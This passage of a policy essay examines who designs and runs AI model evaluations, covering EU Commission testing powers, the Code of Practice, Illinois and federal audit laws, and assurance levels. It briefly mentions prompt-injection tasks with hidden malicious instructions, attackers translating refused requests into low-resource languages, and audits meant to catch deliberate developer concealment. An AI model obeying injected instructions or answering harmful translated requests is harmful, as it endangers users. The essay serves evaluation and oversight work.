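Abdu and Jacobs draw their evidence mainly from how companies and governments talk about evaluation, so it can't show how often a company's test has actually replaced a public decision. They also acknowledge that traditional standards have similar problems. Since around the 1980s, small groups of companies have written some standards without wider consultation, and large firms have pushed for complicated ones that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Abdu and Jacobs therefore don't think calling evaluations "standards"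 and adding a committee would be enough. They want people with relevant expertise, and people affected by AI, to settle the goals before anyone designs the test.

Kalkar and colleagues see the same narrowness in current plans for licensed outside evaluators, which focus on the leading developers and catastrophic risks. They propose that evaluators also examine particular uses. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent test. The employer would have to supply some of the evidence, because the developer may not know how the employer uses the model's recommendations.

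### The case for central design

One good reason to let a few institutions design most tests is that the results are easier to compare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to score different models' answers by the same criteria, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the graders. In 13 of the fraud tasks in its own agent test, a harmless request led the agent to a file or website containing hidden malicious instructions. According to the national teams' analyses, the larger agent handled all 13 safely in Kiswahili, four in English and one in Mandarin. The agent may really have behaved this differently, but each result came from a single run, the translations varied, and different people graded each language. If every country also wrote its own tasks and pass marks, such results would be even harder to interpret.

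Central design also saves money. For the agent test, the institutes had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools, and check that each tool still matched the tasks that used it. A new institute with a small staff can't build a full set of tests from nothing, so the network's guide for outside evaluators covers existing tests but not how to write new ones. This is practical advice, but an evaluator who follows it will mostly measure what someone else thought was worth measuring. The guide also warns that automated scoring can favour whatever is easy for a machine to mark.

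The most important argument for the current priorities is the severity of the risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills ten million people has the same expected death toll as an event certain to kill 10,000. A pandemic engineered with a model's help would also reach Kenya, and a government can't undo a pandemic the way it can correct an unfair credit-scoring system. This justifies spending more on catastrophic risks than on most others, but not spending everything on them. One more test of a model's hacking ability may add little after hundreds of others, while the first test of medical translation into a neglected language could reveal an unknown fault.

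Language also matters when testing for catastrophic risks. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that models produce more harmful content in languages with few digital resources. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa, an attacker can translate the request. Testing safeguards only in English would then overstate how well they protect everyone, including English speakers.

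Central design works best for dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as a model's ability to write a working cyberattack, and less well when the harm depends on local institutions or languages. A joint test can combine central and local design by giving every participant shared tasks and letting each one lead on a particular harm. Adan and colleagues propose something similar, in which each institute would lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models. They also propose that evaluators check AI judges against people in every language. The shared tasks would keep results comparable, but the local ones would cost extra.

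Some African organisations are building their own tests. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that the centre aims to reduce dependence on external assessments. In July 2026, the mobile industry group GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi published a safety benchmark in eight African languages. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 320 participants made more than 42,000 attempts to get a model to misbehave, and about a tenth of these became tests. A third of the tests are in Swahili. The organisers published no model results, so readers can't yet tell which models fail.

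## What do laws take out of the developer's hands?

A law can leave an evaluation to the developer and require only that it publish the results. A stricter law can require the developer to bring in an outsider, or give a government the right to test the model. Lawmakers in Europe and America have written rules of all three kinds, though some haven't taken effect yet and others may never pass.

As of early December 2026, no US law required AI companies to let outsiders evaluate their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an evaluator. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will require companies to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor will check whether the company follows the rules rather than test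 its models.

In the EU, the code that calls for outside evaluators is voluntary, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to test a model without the developer's consent.

### The European Commission's right to test

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. If the information a developer has supplied doesn't settle whether it is complying with the Act, the Commission can evaluate the model to find out, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The Commission can also investigate whether one of the most capable models endangers the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Enforcement starts in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for those already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

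The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) turns this power into detailed rights of access. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. If the evaluation needs it, the Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, which OpenAI's outside evaluators have so far failed to negotiate. According to PPC Land, fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

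The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record the test. Private evaluators who want to keep their questions secret can rarely do this.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, whereas AEF-1's checklist covers only current jobs. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban would exclude some of the people who know most about testing these models, since METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have all worked under recent agreements with developers. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the choice.

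If the danger is urgent and there is preliminary evidence that a developer has broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the market while it investigates, which no private evaluator can do. But Article 92 allows the Commission to test models without requiring it to, so a model can still reach European users before any outsider has examined it.

### When the Code of Practice calls for outsiders

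The Code of Practice is meant to fill this gap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary guidance on how developers can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. In the version reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they also promise to have both their own staff and independent evaluators test for each risk.

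The Code settles several conditions that evaluators otherwise have to negotiate. Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases). The developer may not store or analyse their test questions without permission. Evaluators must also try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers they worry about would.

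A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the full process or was on sale before the Code was published. To qualify, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the old one on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

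The developer runs those tests, so its choice of harness could decide whether an outsider ever sees the model. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1 in one harness and far higher in another. The Code guards against this by requiring strong elicitation and a wide safety margin. It also bars a model that skipped the full process from serving as the reference for the next one, so a developer can't build a chain of exemptions.

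The second exception applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The developer makes that decision with or without an evaluator, so the Code still lets the developer set the pass mark.

Much therefore depends on who counts as qualified. The Commission's AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their expertise and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The criteria include freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. According to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), this work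 concerns evaluators hired by developers, not the experts the Commission appoints for its own tests.

### Illinois and the other states

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the laws in California and New York as generally requiring developers to assess and disclose their risks. The developer still makes all eight decisions in an evaluation, except that these laws set a minimum for what readers see. Illinois is the third state with such a law, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit as the law's main addition.

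The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check that it has done so. The developer picks and pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would disqualify an auditor.

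The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require the auditor to read the material on site and can restrict note-taking. The report must cover the developer's compliance, any important departures from the rules, and its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions, and the state's attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted copy.

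This audit would catch a company that skipped the tests for biological dangers it had promised, but not one that promised only a weak test and ran it faithfully, because the developer writes its own thresholds. A vague framework is also easier to comply with than a precise one. The Act does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A company that dropped its thresholds, as xAI did in 2025, would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

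A company that breaks the Illinois law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These are small sums for the companies concerned, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

Other state proposals deal with who may evaluate AI models. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give the developer a defence if someone sued over harm the model caused. AB 1405, from the same year, would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill as introduced would require a developer to hire a certifier or an auditor.

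### The FRONTIER Act

The most far-reaching American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Department of Commerce.

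This organisation would judge both whether the developer's framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it. To get a licence, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods it intends to use. It would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and it would also cover models the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send the same report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit a bad finding before officials saw it.

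The bill would also stop the developer from setting the pass mark. It counts risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This resembles the comparison in the cost formula for approving a model, but the bill gives no numbers. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. It passes if the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, but fails if the chance is one in 100, which makes it $100 billion. No existing test can reliably tell these probabilities apart, so the verifier's judgement would often decide the result.

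The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records, and its sponsors are rewriting the part that would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including outside audits. In November, Trahan's office described a revision that would let stricter state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text hadn't appeared by the end of the month. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January, a member will have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who is about to join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)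 reports interest in both parties but predicts that divided government will make the timing uncertain.

The table compares the rules that go beyond disclosure:

| Decision | Commission's own test (in force) | EU Code (voluntary) | Illinois audit (from 2028) | FRONTIER Act's licensed verifier (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Commission | Code and developer | State law | Federal law |
| Tasks or other evidence | Commission | Developer and evaluator | Developer's tests, auditor's choice of records | Verifier, under an approved plan |
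| Version | Commission | Developer, within the Code's rules | Developer | Developer and verifier |
| Harness and budget | Commission | Developer and evaluator | Developer | Developer and verifier |
| Scoring and interpretation | Commission | Developer and evaluator | Auditor, for compliance only | Verifier |
| Pass mark | Commission, applying the AI Act | Developer | Developer | Verifier, applying the bill's standard |
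| Who runs the test | Commission or its experts | Evaluator the developer picks | Auditor the developer picks | Licensed verifier the developer picks |
| Who sees the result | Commission, with limits on disclosure | AI Office gets the developer's report | Public and state, with redactions | Government and developer |

Only the Commission can take all eight decisions away from the developer, and it would probably do this for a few models at most. Under the duties that would apply routinely to all large developers, they can choose their own evaluators, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.

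### Four levels of assurance

None of these rules specifies how sure an auditor must be. An auditor could satisfy the Illinois law by reading documents for a few weeks, and a reader might take the result as seriously as a year-long investigation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible from | Estimated cost |
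|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly black-box | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | Already feasible in January 2026 | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
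| AAL-3 | Years, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, including checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

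Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for reaching both assume heavy investment in the necessary tools. AAL-4 would require devices that prove what a computer chip has been doing, several independent audit teams and surprise inspections. It is meant for the highest-stakes cases, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an AI safety agreement.

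The biggest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on the company's statements about anything outside the model. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal tests, reads the records of its decisions, and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. This could reveal that a developer ran ten tests and published three, which outsiders can rarely learn from a system card.

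SecureBio's pre-release tests fit AAL-1 fairly well. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in length and access, but METR relied heavily on Anthropic's existing measurements. The November agreements at OpenAI include months of work with internal records, so the forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible in 2026 looks about right. A FRONTIER Act verifier would stay for years, as at AAL-3, but the bill guarantees only reasonably necessary access.

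The cost estimates are rough, and many of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would get more work if audits became standard. The levels are still useful because each comes with a list of what it can't detect. If a company announced that it had passed an AAL-1 audit, a reader could check the list and see that the auditor could not have detected a determined deception.

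### Objections to compulsory audits

Licensed evaluators may end up serving the companies they are supposed to check, because a developer that can choose among several will be tempted to pick the most lenient, as banks did with credit rating agencies. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision.

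Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that lobbies for licensed verifiers, replies that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Continuing assessment would also partly answer Germer's point about timing, because the verifier would be present while the developer was making decisions.

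The threat of losing a licence works best for failures that happen often. If a lenient verifier approved models that together had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, it would have a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰). The government would need to inspect verifiers' work before anything went wrong. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to do this, with power to withdraw accreditation. At AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. Neither measure would help much if the supervising body came under political or industry influence.

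A shortage of qualified assessors is harder to fix by changing the wording of a law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but supporters of outside testing agree that the field is small. If every large developer needed an audit in the same month, some of the audits would probably be poor.

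The laws allow for a shortage of evaluators in different ways. Illinois gave auditors about 18 months to prepare. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have a year to retain a verifier once the government had licensed one that could take on a client. The verifier could subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for it. These rules also cover few companies. A guaranteed market should persuade more people to train as evaluators, whereas waiting for enough evaluators before requiring their use could take a very long time. The Code's exemption is riskier, because a developer that can go ahead without an evaluator gains from a shortage of them.

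A law can also keep a poor method in use long after researchers have found a better one. If a 2024 statute had required a particular coding benchmark with a fixed token budget, by 2026 the test would have seriously understated what models could do. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill avoids this by licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. A verifier must explain in its plan how its methods will keep up with new technology, and the government can revoke its licence if they become obsolete. The EU Code similarly refers to "state-of-the-art" techniques without listing them.

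This flexibility makes results harder to compare. Two verifiers could use different tests and reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models, and a developer would have a reason to choose the verifier more likely to pass its model. The Department of Commerce could reduce the problem by requiring a few shared tests, updating them often, and letting each verifier choose the rest. Under the bill, the department must already set minimum requirements for assessments.

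Companies and trade groups also object to the cost. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal bill. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, saying it would add to a fragmented set of state rules, but he signed it in 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate covers all kinds of state AI law and rests mostly on extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so it is almost no help in estimating the price of an audit.

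The audits look affordable for the companies that would need them. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost the smallest developer covered by the Illinois law about 0.2% of its annual revenue, and a $5 million audit would cost 1%. Companies would also have to spend staff time and risk leaks, and several states with different rules could each demand a separate report. Federal rules could reduce that duplication. OpenAI endorsed compulsory outside reviews in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.
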